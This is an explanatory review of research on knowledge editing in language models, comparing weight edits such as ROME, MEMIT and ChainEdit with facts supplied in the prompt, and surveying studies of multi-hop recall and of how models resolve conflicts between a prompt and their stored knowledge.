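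| Model | Edits | Propagation, SCR | Propagation, best weight edit | Specificity, SCR | Specificity, best weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Single | 47.8 | 10.7 | 18.5 | 12.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | Sequential | 38.7 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Single | 34.7 | 7.2 | 11.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Sequential | 29.5 | 2.2 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Single | 41.9 | 18.0 | 15.5 | 13.5 |
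| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Sequential | 45.3 | 7.6 | 15.5 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sequential | 46.4 | 8.6 | 16.0 | 10.3 |

SCR had the highest propagation in every row, by at least 23 points. The single-edit rows are the most informative, because many accumulated weight edits break a model, which would by itself give SCR a large lead in the sequential tests. After 100 ROME edits, for example, the DeepSeek model's average score on a set of mathematics tests fell from 53 to 0. SCR still leads in propagation after a single edit, which does far less harm.

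Higher edit success doesn't explain the gap either. On Qwen3-14B with single edits, ROME, a weight edit, got the edited fact right 68.5% of the time, and SCR, which uses a prompt, only 49.3%. Yet propagation to consequences was 34.7% for SCR, about six times ROME's 5.5%. This answers the main worry about RippleEdits, at least for this model.

Putting the edit in the prompt as text also seems to matter, because leaving the weights intact was not enough to make consequences follow. GRACE, another method in the study, leaves the original weights unchanged but stores each edit as vectors from inside the model. On Llama-2-13B, it got 47.8% of single edits right, but its propagation was 4.7%, the same as the unedited model's.

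The specificity scores apparently measure whether an answer is correct, not whether it stayed the same, because the unedited Llama-2-13B scores only 12.6% and would score 100% if compared with itself. Ren and colleagues separately compared each answer token by token with the unedited model's answer. With single edits, 64.7% of the answers to unrelated questions were identical under SCR, compared with 20.7% under AlphaEdit and 2.8% under ROME. In the sequential test, SCR fell to 46.0%, below the 67.2% of WISE, a method that stores edits in additional weights. SCR's retrieved edits therefore changed the wording of more than half of the unrelated answers in that test, though many of the new wordings may have meant the same thing.

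WISE also beats SCR on specificity in a few other cases, but sometimes only because it makes so few edits successfully. With sequential edits to Llama-3.1-8B using false facts about popular subjects, WISE scored 29.4% on specificity and SCR 28.4%, but only 0.4% of WISE's edits succeeded. In the same test, SCR scored 32.9% on propagation and the best weight-editing method scored 8.1%.

In another experiment, models whose weights already contained the edits also received the retrieved facts in the prompt. After AlphaEdit had written the full zsRE set into Llama-3.1-8B, adding the relevant edits to the prompt raised propagation from 8.6% to 26.8%. The unedited model scored 46.4% with the same kind of prompt. After 100 ROME edits, every score was zero, even with retrieval. Accumulated weight edits had therefore reduced the model's ability to use facts given in the prompt.

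The pattern was similar for edits that describe a whole event with several linked facts. On single event edits to Llama-3.1-8B, propagation was 43.6% for SCR and 18.5% for the best weight edit. This test is slightly less fair to the weight edits, because SCR received the original description, while they received separate triples that GPT-4o had extracted from it, which may have lost detail.

The exact margins may not be reliable. AlphaEdit's results depend heavily on its settings and on the model, and in sequential tests it scored close to zero on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with every setting tried. A better-tuned weight edit might close part of the gap. SCR's edit success on Qwen3-14B was also oddly lower with single edits (49%) than with sequential ones (85%), although a longer list should only make retrieval harder. The largest model tested has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the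 leading models of 2026. Still, the lead in propagation is too large and too consistent across models for these problems to reverse it.

SCR's advantage comes with slower answers. With 100 edits to Llama-3.1-8B, SCR took about 1.7 seconds per question, compared with 0.8 seconds after AlphaEdit. But AlphaEdit needed about 14 seconds to make each edit, while SCR only had to store a sentence.

### Writing the consequences into the weights

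If a weight edit doesn't update a fact's consequences, one solution is to work them out first and write them into the weights too. ChainEdit does this with logical rules. To find the rules, Dong and colleagues searched Wikidata for paths that often connect the same two entities as a given relation. For example, a person's nationality usually matches the country of the city where they were born. They kept the roughly 180 rules that the language model rated as true or usually true.

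Suppose an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, as in the paper's own example. ChainEdit then takes these steps:

1. It finds a rule that applies to fathers, such as "a person's mother is the spouse of their father".
2. It asks the model to complete "The spouse of Carol is", and the model answers "Mary".
3. It forms the new triple (Alice, mother, Mary).
4. It writes both facts into the weights with an ordinary method such as MEMIT.

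On the popular subset of RippleEdits, ChainEdit raised MEMIT's logical generalisation on Llama-3-8B from 18.6% to 58.7%, but edit success fell from 99.8% to 90.0%. With a version of MEMIT that better handles several facts about one subject, edit success was 98.2% and logical generalisation was 61.5%.

The gain is large but narrow. With MEMIT, accuracy on the two compositionality criteria, which Dong and colleagues combine into one score, rose only from 34.3% to 37.4%. ChainEdit gives the model more facts to recall, and only for the relations that the rules cover, but doesn't make it better at drawing consequences. Dong and colleagues chose those relations from RippleEdits, so the result probably overstates how much ChainEdit would help with an arbitrary edit. They also warn that the number of derived edits could grow exponentially as the rule set expands.

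Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, start from a similar list of consequences but plan all the changes together. Their method, JNO, also lists nearby facts that should stay the same. As in ROME, each fact i that should change has a key kᵢ and a new value vᵢ, and W is the weight matrix. JNO chooses the values by minimising

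Σᵢ −log P(oᵢ\* | vᵢ) + α Σᵢ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σᵢ﹤ⱼ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first term makes each value produce its new object oᵢ\*. The second keeps the changes small and penalises them more when dᵢ is large, which happens when the value's key has nearly the same direction as the key of a fact that should not change. The third pulls two values together when their keys are close (sᵢⱼ is roughly one over the squared distance), since a single matrix can't easily map two similar keys to very different values. If the planned values still don't produce the right objects, JNO does not make the edit.

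On Llama-3-8B with popular subjects, JNO scored 72.1% on logical generalisation, compared with 63.1% for the best of the nine other methods in the main comparison. It also scored highest on compositionality (58.2%, next best 49.3%) and relation specificity (72.4%, next best 58.7%). But edit success dropped from about 99% to 96%, mostly because of the refused edits. Without the refusals, edit success was 98.9%, and logical generalisation was 66.4%, still above the other methods.

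Comparing the two studies helps to separate the sources of these gains.

| Weight edit on Llama-3-8B | Derived facts also written in? | Logical generalisation | Compositionality | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | No | 18.6 | 34.3 | 38.0 |
| MEMIT with ChainEdit | Yes | 58.7 | 37.4 | 41.9 |
| MEMIT in the JNO study | Yes | 58.3 | 38.9 | 43.5 |
| JNO | Yes | 72.1 | 58.2 | 72.4 |

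Huang and colleagues gave every competing method the same derived facts that JNO used, which is why their MEMIT score is much higher than the score for MEMIT without those facts. The studies differ in other ways, including whether edits accumulate, but the two versions of MEMIT with derived facts score almost the same. Most of the improvement in logical generalisation therefore seems to come from including the derived facts in the edit. Planning the changes jointly adds less to logical generalisation but accounts for most of the improvement on the other two measures.

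Neither study's main comparison includes a prompted edit, so it remains unclear whether these methods now match prompting. ChainEdit's 58.7% is not directly comparable with the 57.2% that the "Imagine that" sentence reached on LLaMA-7B for popular subjects, because the models differ and the older figure counts only successful edits and consequences that the model could have known. When Dong and colleagues removed questions that relied on facts the model lacked, MEMIT with ChainEdit rose to 74.8%.

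A fair comparison would also have to include the derived facts in the prompt. ChainEdit produces them as ordinary statements, such as "Alice's mother is Mary", which could go into a prompt as easily as into the weights. The "Imagine that" sentence didn't include them, so the model had to work out every consequence itself.

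## Why does a fact in the prompt reach further?

A model can read a fact in its prompt at any point in its computation, whereas a weight edit usually acts only in certain layers and only when the edited subject's name appears. This probably explains much of why a single new fact carries through to its consequences better from a prompt than from a weight edit. Weight edits also tend to teach the model to produce one particular answer, even to questions that need a different one. When many edits accumulate, they damage the model's ability to use any fact.

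### Where the second lookup happens

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. The question never names Lennon, who is called the bridge entity. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced such questions through six open models. To find out what a vector inside the model encodes, they copied it into a second prompt that makes the model describe whatever entity it receives. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first became readable at around layer 8, at the last token of the song's name. The final answer became readable at around layer 17, at the last token of the question. The method misses many bridge entities, finding them in only 49% of the questions that this model answered correctly.

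The later layers therefore have to supply the second fact, and sometimes they can't, even in an unedited model. Biran and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong although it could answer each half separately. They copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one and continued the computation from there, giving the model a second pass through the layers in between. For up to 66% of these questions, some choice of layers produced the right answer. That figure is an upper limit, because they picked the best pair of layers for each question after seeing the results.

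Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, applied the same idea to weight edits. One of their examples changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford and then asks for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, a question like this works roughly as follows:

1. The early layers recall facts about Picasso at the tokens of his name, including his citizenship.
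2. Attention carries "Spain" to the last token of the question, where it is most readable in layers 15 to 17.
3. The feed-forward parts of layers 17 to 21 use "Spain" to recall the capital, which is most readable in layers 21 to 24.

ROME and similar methods store "Hartford" in earlier layers, under a key k\* computed from the name "Spain". For any other key k, ROME's edit adds Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk to the layer's output. This term is close to zero unless k resembles k\*. The question contains "Picasso" but not "Spain", so it doesn't trigger the edit. By the time the last token encodes "Spain", the computation has passed the edited layers, and the later layers still produce "Madrid".

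If this account is right, an edit should work better when it changes the first fact in a chain than when it changes the second. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this with PMET, a refinement of MEMIT. GPT-J answered 64.3% of two-hop questions correctly when the edit changed the first fact and 2.9% when it changed the second. The gap was much smaller on the 3,000 MQuAKE questions, many of which have longer chains or several edits, with scores of 12.1% for edits early in the chain and 6.5% for edits at the end.

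Having the model reason step by step helped only a little, even though writing out the intermediate steps should make the word "Spain" appear in the text and trigger the edit. Accuracy on the questions with the edit at the end rose from 6.5% to 11.9%, and the model still gave the old answer 43% of the time. A missing trigger is therefore only part of the problem.

The repair, IFMET, makes a second edit in deeper layers, using a two-hop sentence such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". Accuracy on the same questions rose to 33.4% without step-by-step reasoning. On a smaller test set, PMET scored 15.9% and IFMET 28.4%. Editing the deeper layers with the ordinary one-hop sentence gave only 17.7%, and editing the shallow layers with the two-hop sentence gave 15.1%. The edit apparently has to be in the right layers and in the form the model uses to retrieve the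 fact there. These results probably overstate the gains, because IFMET took its two-hop sentences from the facts in MQuAKE itself.

The layer-by-layer account works best for two-hop questions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same order, with the bridge entity in place by layer 5 and the final answer emerging in later layers. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found no inversion on two-hop questions, but longer chains often broke the order. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer was readable at the last token by layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject only at layer 5.6. They suggest that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, and that later attention layers pick out the relevant ones. For longer chains, a weight edit may therefore fail for reasons that a fixed order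 of lookups doesn't explain.

### What the prompt changes

Now suppose the prompt contains "Assume the capital of Spain is Hartford" and the weights are unchanged. The model still has to work out that Picasso was a Spanish citizen. But once "Spain" reaches the last token, attention in any later layer can read from the sentence in the prompt, so the new capital no longer has to come from a particular feed-forward layer. If the model writes several tokens before answering, each new token starts another pass through all the layers, with the sentence still available to attention.

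This path is an inference from how attention works, since the studies above traced facts stored in weights, not facts in a prompt. The model still has to retrieve the other links in the chain from its weights. If the edit changes the first link, as with the citizenship of Tesla's new CEO, the model can look up the second too late, just as an unedited model can.

A model can also easily copy text from its prompt, and some tests of propagation reward copying. *PropMEND* (2025), a paper on weight edits designed to propagate, reports that 31.9% of the propagation questions in its RippleEdits test set have answers that appear word for word in the edit sentence. If the edit makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince, a model can answer "Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling?" by repeating the other name in the sentence. This overlap probably inflates the scores of prompted edits. It may also inflate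 the scores of weight edits, because a weight edit makes the model more likely to produce the new object whether or not it fits the question.

### Learning an answer instead of a fact

Most weight edits raise the probability of one answer after one kind of sentence. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test set called EVOKE to measure how this affects answers to other questions. In the paper's main example, an edit changes the founder of Microsoft to Steve Jobs. When asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended, the edited model may answer "Steve Jobs" instead of naming a college.

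The table shows the average probability (%) that GPT-J assigned to each of three possible answers to multi-hop questions. In the example, the new object would be Steve Jobs, the right answer Reed College and the old answer Harvard.

| Edit | New object | Right answer | Old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 5.2 | 12.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 42.5 | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| ROME | 41.0 | 18.0 | 3.7 |
| MEMIT | 25.8 | 18.5 | 5.8 |
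| ROME with LTI | 11.1 | 17.2 | 6.4 |
| MEMIT with LTI | 16.4 | 17.0 | 7.2 |

ROME more than tripled the probability of the right answer, so the edit did propagate to some extent. But it raised the probability of the edit's new object far more. The old answer lost most of its probability, and the new object replaced it as the most likely wrong answer.

Here the question names Microsoft and the edit changes too much, whereas in the Picasso example the question doesn't name the edited subject and the edit changes too little. ROME ties the new object mainly to the subject. When questions asked about other properties of the same subject, such as the year Microsoft was founded, the new object's probability was 54.2%. When they asked about the same relation for another company, it was only 2.5%. Fine-tuning spread the new object to both kinds of question, with probabilities of 37.5% and 56.5%,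 respectively.

Training on more wordings of the edited fact made MEMIT worse on every measure except paraphrases, presumably because every new wording still ended in the same answer. Adding other facts about the subject, such as Microsoft's headquarters, reduced the overfitting.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues got a larger reduction with LTI (Learn the Inference), which uses the prompted model as a teacher. While computing the edit, LTI gives an unedited copy of the model the new fact followed by the question. It then pushes the edited model, which doesn't see the new fact in its prompt, towards the same internal representation of the subject and the same output probabilities. With ROME on GPT-J, this cut the new object's probability from 41.0% to 11.1%, but the probability of the right answer also fell slightly, from 18.0% to 17.2%. Overfitting therefore explains why a wrong answer often outranks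 the right one after a weight edit, but removing much of it didn't make the model better at finding the consequence.

A sentence in the prompt has some of the same effect. When Zhang, Ye and colleagues put the false fact about Microsoft before a question about who founded Amazon, unedited GPT-J gave the new object an average probability of 4.6%. The average was 26.1% when they had also edited the model with ROME.

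### Facts that depend on the text before them

Training on longer passages creates another kind of dependence. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on passages containing several facts and then asked about each fact separately. The later a fact came in its passage, the worse the models recalled it. One measure of overlap with the right answer fell by up to 56%.

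Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the model learning each fact together with the text that precedes it. If a passage gives Lionel Messi's date of birth and then says that he won the 2022 World Cup, the model may learn to produce the second fact only after the first. To check this, they put the preceding text before the question, making sure it didn't contain the answer, and the probability of the right answer almost recovered. The weights did contain the fact, but a short question was not enough for the model to recall it.

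They also prove that a single training step can cause this in a simplified transformer. Suppose the model predicts the next token from a weighted mixture of two earlier tokens, a relevant one p and an incidental one q. A gradient step toward a new answer raises that answer's score for inputs that resemble the whole mixture. The model then gives the new answer when p and q are both present, but without q the resemblance is weaker and the model gives the answer it already associated with p. The proof assumes that there is only one training example and that p and q receive nearly all the attention, so it shows how the effect can arise but not how large it is in a real model.

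Splitting the passages into separate sentences helped later facts slightly and hurt earlier ones, perhaps because a sentence that begins with "He" no longer makes clear who it is about. Zhou and colleagues' method, COIN, reduced context reliance by 45% by penalising the model when its prediction from the last few tokens differs from its prediction from the whole passage.

Context reliance matters less for edits such as changing Tesla's CEO, which have little text before them. ROME also computes its key with many random prefixes, so its edits should depend less on any particular opening. Putting the fact in the prompt avoids the problem more simply, because the text the model relies on is always there when it answers.

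### Damage to everything else

Ren and colleagues explain the failures of weight edits differently. They propose that even a small change to the weights can badly distort parts of the model's internal representations that normally vary very little.

To measure this, they run n inputs through a model and collect the hidden vectors at one layer. After subtracting the average vector, they find a set of perpendicular directions uₖ, ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. Each direction has a singular value σₖ, and σₖ/√n is the typical size of a vector's component in that direction. If an edit shifts a hidden vector by Δh, the shift along uₖ is cₖ = uₖᵀΔh. The relative change is the size of this shift divided by the typical size of the component:

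Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ

When R is 1, the edit moves the component by as much as it typically varies from one input to another. At layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest singular value is 4,922 and the smallest is 0.0000385. The same absolute shift therefore gives an R about 128 million times larger in the weakest direction than in the strongest. A shift that is a thousandth of the normal variation in the strongest direction is about 128,000 times the normal variation in the weakest.

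The argument rests on three assumptions:

- The hidden vectors vary by very unequal amounts in different directions, which Ren and colleagues call dimensional collapse.
- Each edit is small enough for a linear approximation to describe its effect.
- The main directions stay roughly the same after an edit.

Their measurements support the first assumption and, for single edits, broadly support the second. The third holds reasonably well for the strong directions early in a series of edits, but the weak directions soon drift. If every edit pushed the same way, R would grow in proportion to the number of edits. Ren and colleagues think the drift makes the real damage worse than this proportional growth would imply.

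As they acknowledge, a large R doesn't by itself mean the model will fail. A direction that barely varies may carry little information that later layers use. The smallest singular value at layer 30 is also less than a hundred-millionth of the largest, a ratio too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to resolve reliably, so it may partly reflect rounding error. Their finding that a single edit often pushes R above 1 in many directions is probably more important than the extreme case.

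As evidence that R matters for behaviour, Ren and colleagues report that propagation fell as R rose over a series of edits. The rank correlation was −0.86 for ROME and −0.81 for MEMIT, but for AlphaEdit it was 0.35 and not statistically significant. These correlations are weak evidence that R caused the fall, since other kinds of damage can also increase with the number of edits. Ren and colleagues describe the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis.

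Damage of this kind fits the collapse of many methods after a long series of edits, but it is a less convincing explanation for poor propagation after one edit. Ten ROME edits lowered the average mathematics score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by only 2.7 points, so the model could evidently still reason. Yet after a single ROME edit, its propagation score was less than half of what it reached with retrieved text in the prompt.

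### The same facts in training and in the prompt

Editing methods differ in many ways at once, so a cleaner test is to give a model the same new information either through ordinary training or in its prompt. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, did this with invented people. One fact might be that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 wordings of each question and answer, along with worked two-hop questions about other people. Then they asked where Russ's spouse was born.

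The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and usually combined them when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Without training on these facts, Llama 3 8B did better than chance when both facts were in its prompt, even though the prompt also contained facts about ten other couples in random order. Training could also produce some immediate two-hop answers, but only when both facts appeared in the same training document.

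Balesni and colleagues also tested whether the order of the layers caused the failure. If it were the only cause, about half of the fact pairs should be in the right order by chance, and accuracy should be around 50%. They forced the right order by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second into layers 12 to 24, but the model still couldn't combine them. Similarly, in IFMET, editing deeper layers with one-hop sentences barely improved multi-hop accuracy. Storing a fact in the right place seems insufficient if training has only taught the model to recall it when asked directly.

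Balesni and colleagues speculate that the trouble lies in the bridge entity, the name that links the two facts. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, but the second lookup needs "Hay" as an input, and the model may represent the two differently. Writing the name out would solve this by turning the output into input. They also speculate that when both facts are in the prompt, the model can attend to both at once and needs no lookup in its weights.

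Another test in the same study is closer to a real edit. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on invented links to real things, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and then asked about the language's creator or release year. Without written reasoning, the model answered about 20% of these questions correctly, although it recalled the trained links more than 99% of the time and the real facts about 65% of the time. A model can therefore combine a fact trained into its weights with older knowledge, but it does so far less often than its recall of the separate facts would allow.

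*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of inferences on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model. One data set pairs fictional celebrities with descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington" with the director of an invented film. Given a description, the model had to pick the matching name, having seen that pair with the name first. With the whole data set in the prompt, Gemini scored close to 100%. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, because it always chose names that had appeared as answers during training. This looks like the overfitting in EVOKE, although it came from ordinary fine-tuning on thousands of examples rather than a single edit.

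The prompt's advantage varied across other tests. It was large for simple syllogisms, but noticeable but modest for reversals of made-up comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Lampinen and colleagues also built a larger network of 110 categories with invented names, modelled on real animals and objects. In this network, the prompt helped with reversals and syllogisms, but barely helped when the documents gave only a category's parent and the model had to infer everything else about it. Fine-tuned models also did better than chance on reversals in this network, perhaps because they could also infer the answer from related facts.

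They closed the gap by making the training data more explicit. They put the documents in a model's prompt, had it write out reversals and other consequences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then often did better than the prompted one. ChainEdit's derived facts improve weight edits in much the same way. A model can store the consequences in its weights if the training data includes them, whereas a model with the original facts in its prompt can work out many of the consequences when asked.

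Lampinen and colleagues' main results all come from one model. They also note that nonsense words can make reasoning from a prompt harder, which would make the advantage of prompting look smaller than it is for ordinary names.

### Training the weights to imitate the prompt

If a prompted model handles consequences well, an obvious idea is to train the unprompted model to behave in the same way. *In-Context Editing* does this by comparing the model's output for a question q with its output when a statement c of the new fact comes first. The training loss is

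L = L_FT + λ D_KL( p(x | c, q) ‖ p(x | q) )

where x is the output, L_FT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the new answer and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The method recomputes the prompted distribution as the weights change, because the original model may not follow the statement reliably. Training aims for a state in which adding c makes no difference.

The table shows propagation scores on Llama-2-7B-Chat, in per cent. FT-M is plain fine-tuning of the same five layers.

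| Method | Recent facts | zsRE | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 36.6 | 52.9 | 42.5 |
| FT-M | 59.3 | 54.5 | 72.4 |
| *In-Context Editing* | 61.0 | 55.5 | 73.5 |

Imitating the prompt beat ROME easily on two of the three sets, but it beat plain fine-tuning by less than two points on each. Most of the improvement over ROME therefore doesn't come from the prompt. Specificity improved more clearly, by 3 to 5 points over FT-M on these sets.

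One likely reason is that the method samples the prompted model's output only for the edited question and the text that follows the answer. If the edit makes Jack Ma the CEO of Tesla, the training data includes the prompted model's answer about who the CEO is, but not its answer about the CEO's citizenship. LTI has the same restriction, and it also reduced side effects without making the right consequence more probable.

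Later work on context distillation, which trains a prompt's effect into the weights, has concentrated on getting the model to learn the facts at all. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares two ways of using a teacher that can see a document. The student can learn from text the teacher writes, or it can write its own text and learn from the teacher's corrections. Learning from its own text often works better for teaching behaviour, but it worked worse for new facts on two document question sets. A student without the document can't guess an arbitrary code, so its own attempts rarely get far enough for the correction to help. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) tests Qwen3-4B on invented facts in which every made-up word appears only once, so no two facts can form a chain and the test measures recall but not propagation.

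### Is the prompted model only supposing?

A sceptic could object that all these comparisons are unfair, because a model that reads "Imagine that Jack Ma would have been the CEO of Tesla" may only be reasoning about a hypothetical, without coming to believe anything new. Good reasoning from the premise would then be weak evidence that its knowledge has changed.

If knowledge means what the model can answer from its weights, the objection is correct. *In-Context Editing*'s training goal provides a simple test: whether the answers stay the same when the statement of the new fact is removed. A weight edit can pass in principle, but an in-context edit must fail because removing the statement undoes it.

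The objection affects some measurements more than others. Edit success is the least informative, since a model can succeed by copying a name. Propagation from a false fact shows that a model can reason with the fact, but not that it would apply the fact unprompted. The "Imagine that" wording may also explain some of the "unknown" replies in Cohen and colleagues' tests, since supposing one fact doesn't determine everything connected with it. Specificity is also harder to interpret, because a hypothetical doesn't determine how much of the rest of the world should stay the same.

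The objection is weaker against the controlled tests with invented names. The models had learned nothing about Russ or Daphne Barrington beforehand, so they had no earlier belief to set aside, and the facts were equally fictional in training and in the prompt. The prompt still led to better inferences, so the advantage does not depend on the model treating the facts as hypothetical. The difference in availability remains, because the model reads the facts when they are in the prompt but has to recall them when they were learned in training.

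Weight edits don't always change what a model believes either. Zhou and colleagues' models could recall some trained facts well only after the passage that originally came before them, and a ROME-edited model may name Steve Jobs when asked for a college. If someone wants correct answers about Tesla's new CEO and can include the sentence stating that fact in every prompt, it makes little practical difference whether the model believes it. It matters much more if the sentence might be missing or the model's earlier belief is strong enough to override it.

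## How strongly must a fact be held before it resists the prompt?

In the best models tested, a single contradicting sentence usually overrides even a famous fact, as long as nothing else in the prompt supports the old answer. How strongly a model holds a fact matters much more once the model has already given its own answer, and in smaller or less compliant models. The usual measure is the context-following rate, the share of questions on which a model gives the prompt's answer when that answer conflicts with its parametric knowledge. Facts for which the old answer remains the model's top answer even after an in-context edit are called stubborn knowledge.

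### Stubborn models in 2021, receptive ones in 2023

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. The model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the United States fought in the First World War.

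The model was T5, a text generator from Google, fine-tuned to answer questions from retrieved passages. The results cover only questions it had answered correctly from the original passage. After the name in the passage was swapped for a new one, a T5 trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, went back to the original answer up to 20% of the time. One trained on questions about news stories did so up to 75% of the time. Many of the remaining answers matched neither name.

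Much of this stubbornness seems to have come from the fine-tuning. Longpre and colleagues measured it with the ratio

M = p_old / (p_old + p_new)

where p_old and p_new are the shares of questions that got the old and the new answer. For the model trained on Natural Questions, M was 29.5% on its own training questions but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never appeared in training. Models that had trained on badly matched passages also ignored passages more often, presumably because they had learned that the passage was little help. Adding altered passages to the training data cut the 29.5% to 2.6%. Size mattered too. On familiar questions, M rose from under 15% to at least 50% between the smallest T5, with 60 million parameters, and the largest, with 11 billion.

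Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found nearly the opposite in eight general-purpose models, including GPT-4. They asked each model questions from PopQA, a set built from Wikidata triples, and recorded its answers. When they swapped a name in a supporting passage, as Longpre and colleagues had done, the models often kept their own answer. But swapping a name can leave clues that the passage was altered, as when it calls London the capital of the United States but still mentions the Washington Monument. Xie and colleagues therefore also had ChatGPT write a coherent passage for each false answer, and most models switched to that answer. With two such passages in the prompt and none for the old answer, M ranged from 1.7% for Vicuna-7B to 15.8% for PaLM 2, with GPT-4 at 8.9%.

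Coherence explains a good part of the disagreement, since the same models tended to keep their old answers with one kind of passage and switch with the other. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because T5 had also trained on the questions where it kept its old answers most often. Xie and colleagues looked at 50 cases where a model kept its old answer despite a coherent passage. Most involved common sense that is hard to override, or a passage that didn't directly contradict that answer.

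They also found an early sign that famous facts are harder to override. When the prompt contained one passage supporting GPT-4's own answer and another supporting a different answer, GPT-4 kept its own answer on about 80% of questions about the most popular subjects.

### Five models and 450 questions

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested how a subject's popularity affects more recent models. The study divided 450 PopQA questions into three equal groups by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views: 27 to 373 for obscure subjects, 379 to 2,864 for the middle group, and 2,893 to 492,490 for famous ones. For each question, Jeripity Venkata drew a false answer at random from the same Wikidata property and stated it flatly, for instance attributing a Gus Trikonis film to David Nutter.

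The models received no system prompt, and the temperature was 0, which makes a model choose its most probable token at each step. The prompts were very short:

| Condition | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Closed book | The question alone |
| Lone sentence | The false sentence, then the question |
| Quoted answer | "You said", the model's closed-book answer, "Now:", the false sentence and the question |
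| Earlier turn | A conversation in which the model has already given its closed-book answer, then "New source disagrees.", the false sentence and the question again |
| Trust the document | "Based ONLY on the following document, answer the question", a ban on prior knowledge, the false sentence and the question |
| Trust yourself | A warning that the document may contain errors, "Use your own knowledge, not the document", the false sentence and the question |

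The lone sentence is close to a plain-prompt edit without the word "Assume" or "Imagine". The next table gives the context-following rates (%) for a lone sentence and for one that comes after the model's own answer.

| Model | Lone sentence, obscure | Lone sentence, famous | Earlier turn, obscure | Earlier turn, middle | Earlier turn, famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 88.0 | 71.7 |
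| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 86.0 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 52.0 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 78.7 | 53.8 |

When the only context was one sentence stating the false fact, Claude and GPT-5.5 gave the false answer about as often for famous subjects as for obscure ones. Over all 450 questions, they gave it 99.1% and 98.4% of the time, respectively. Only Llama kept its own answer noticeably often, on 60 questions. It had answered most of these correctly when asked without any context. In a few others, the randomly drawn false answer was absurd, such as an Assyrian king from around 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

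### After the model has given its own answer

Once a model had answered for itself, popularity made a large difference. Jeripity Venkata fitted a logistic regression for each model, which has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + β log(v + 1)

where p is the probability of following the false sentence and v is the subject's monthly page views. A negative β means that more popular subjects resist more. For Claude, β was −0.391. If the logarithm is the natural one, ten times as many page views multiply the odds of following by about 10^(−0.391), or 0.41. A subject on which Claude would follow the sentence 90% of the time would then drop to about 79% if it were ten times as popular. So the decline is gradual, and no particular level of fame marks the point where a fact starts to resist.

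Llama, DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 had similar slopes, between −0.38 and −0.45. Gemini's slope was the steepest, at −0.50, although its rates in the table are almost flat. This estimate is very uncertain (95% interval −0.90 to −0.10) because Gemini so rarely rejected the false sentence. When Jeripity Venkata counted replies that matched neither answer as a third outcome, the effect of popularity on Gemini was no longer statistically significant.

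DeepSeek kept its old answers less often than its low rates of following the false sentence suggest. After an earlier turn, 25.5% of its replies matched neither the old answer nor the false one, compared with at most 5.9% for the other models. Overall, it followed the false sentence on 53.4% of questions, so it gave its old answer on only about 21%.

It's less clear why the earlier turn has this effect. Quoting the old answer in the user's message, introduced by "You said", did much less. GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time, compared with 84.0% when the answer appeared as its own earlier reply. For Claude, the rates were 94.2% and 85.1%. Jeripity Venkata suggests that these models treat a quoted answer as the user's claim, and only their own words as a commitment.

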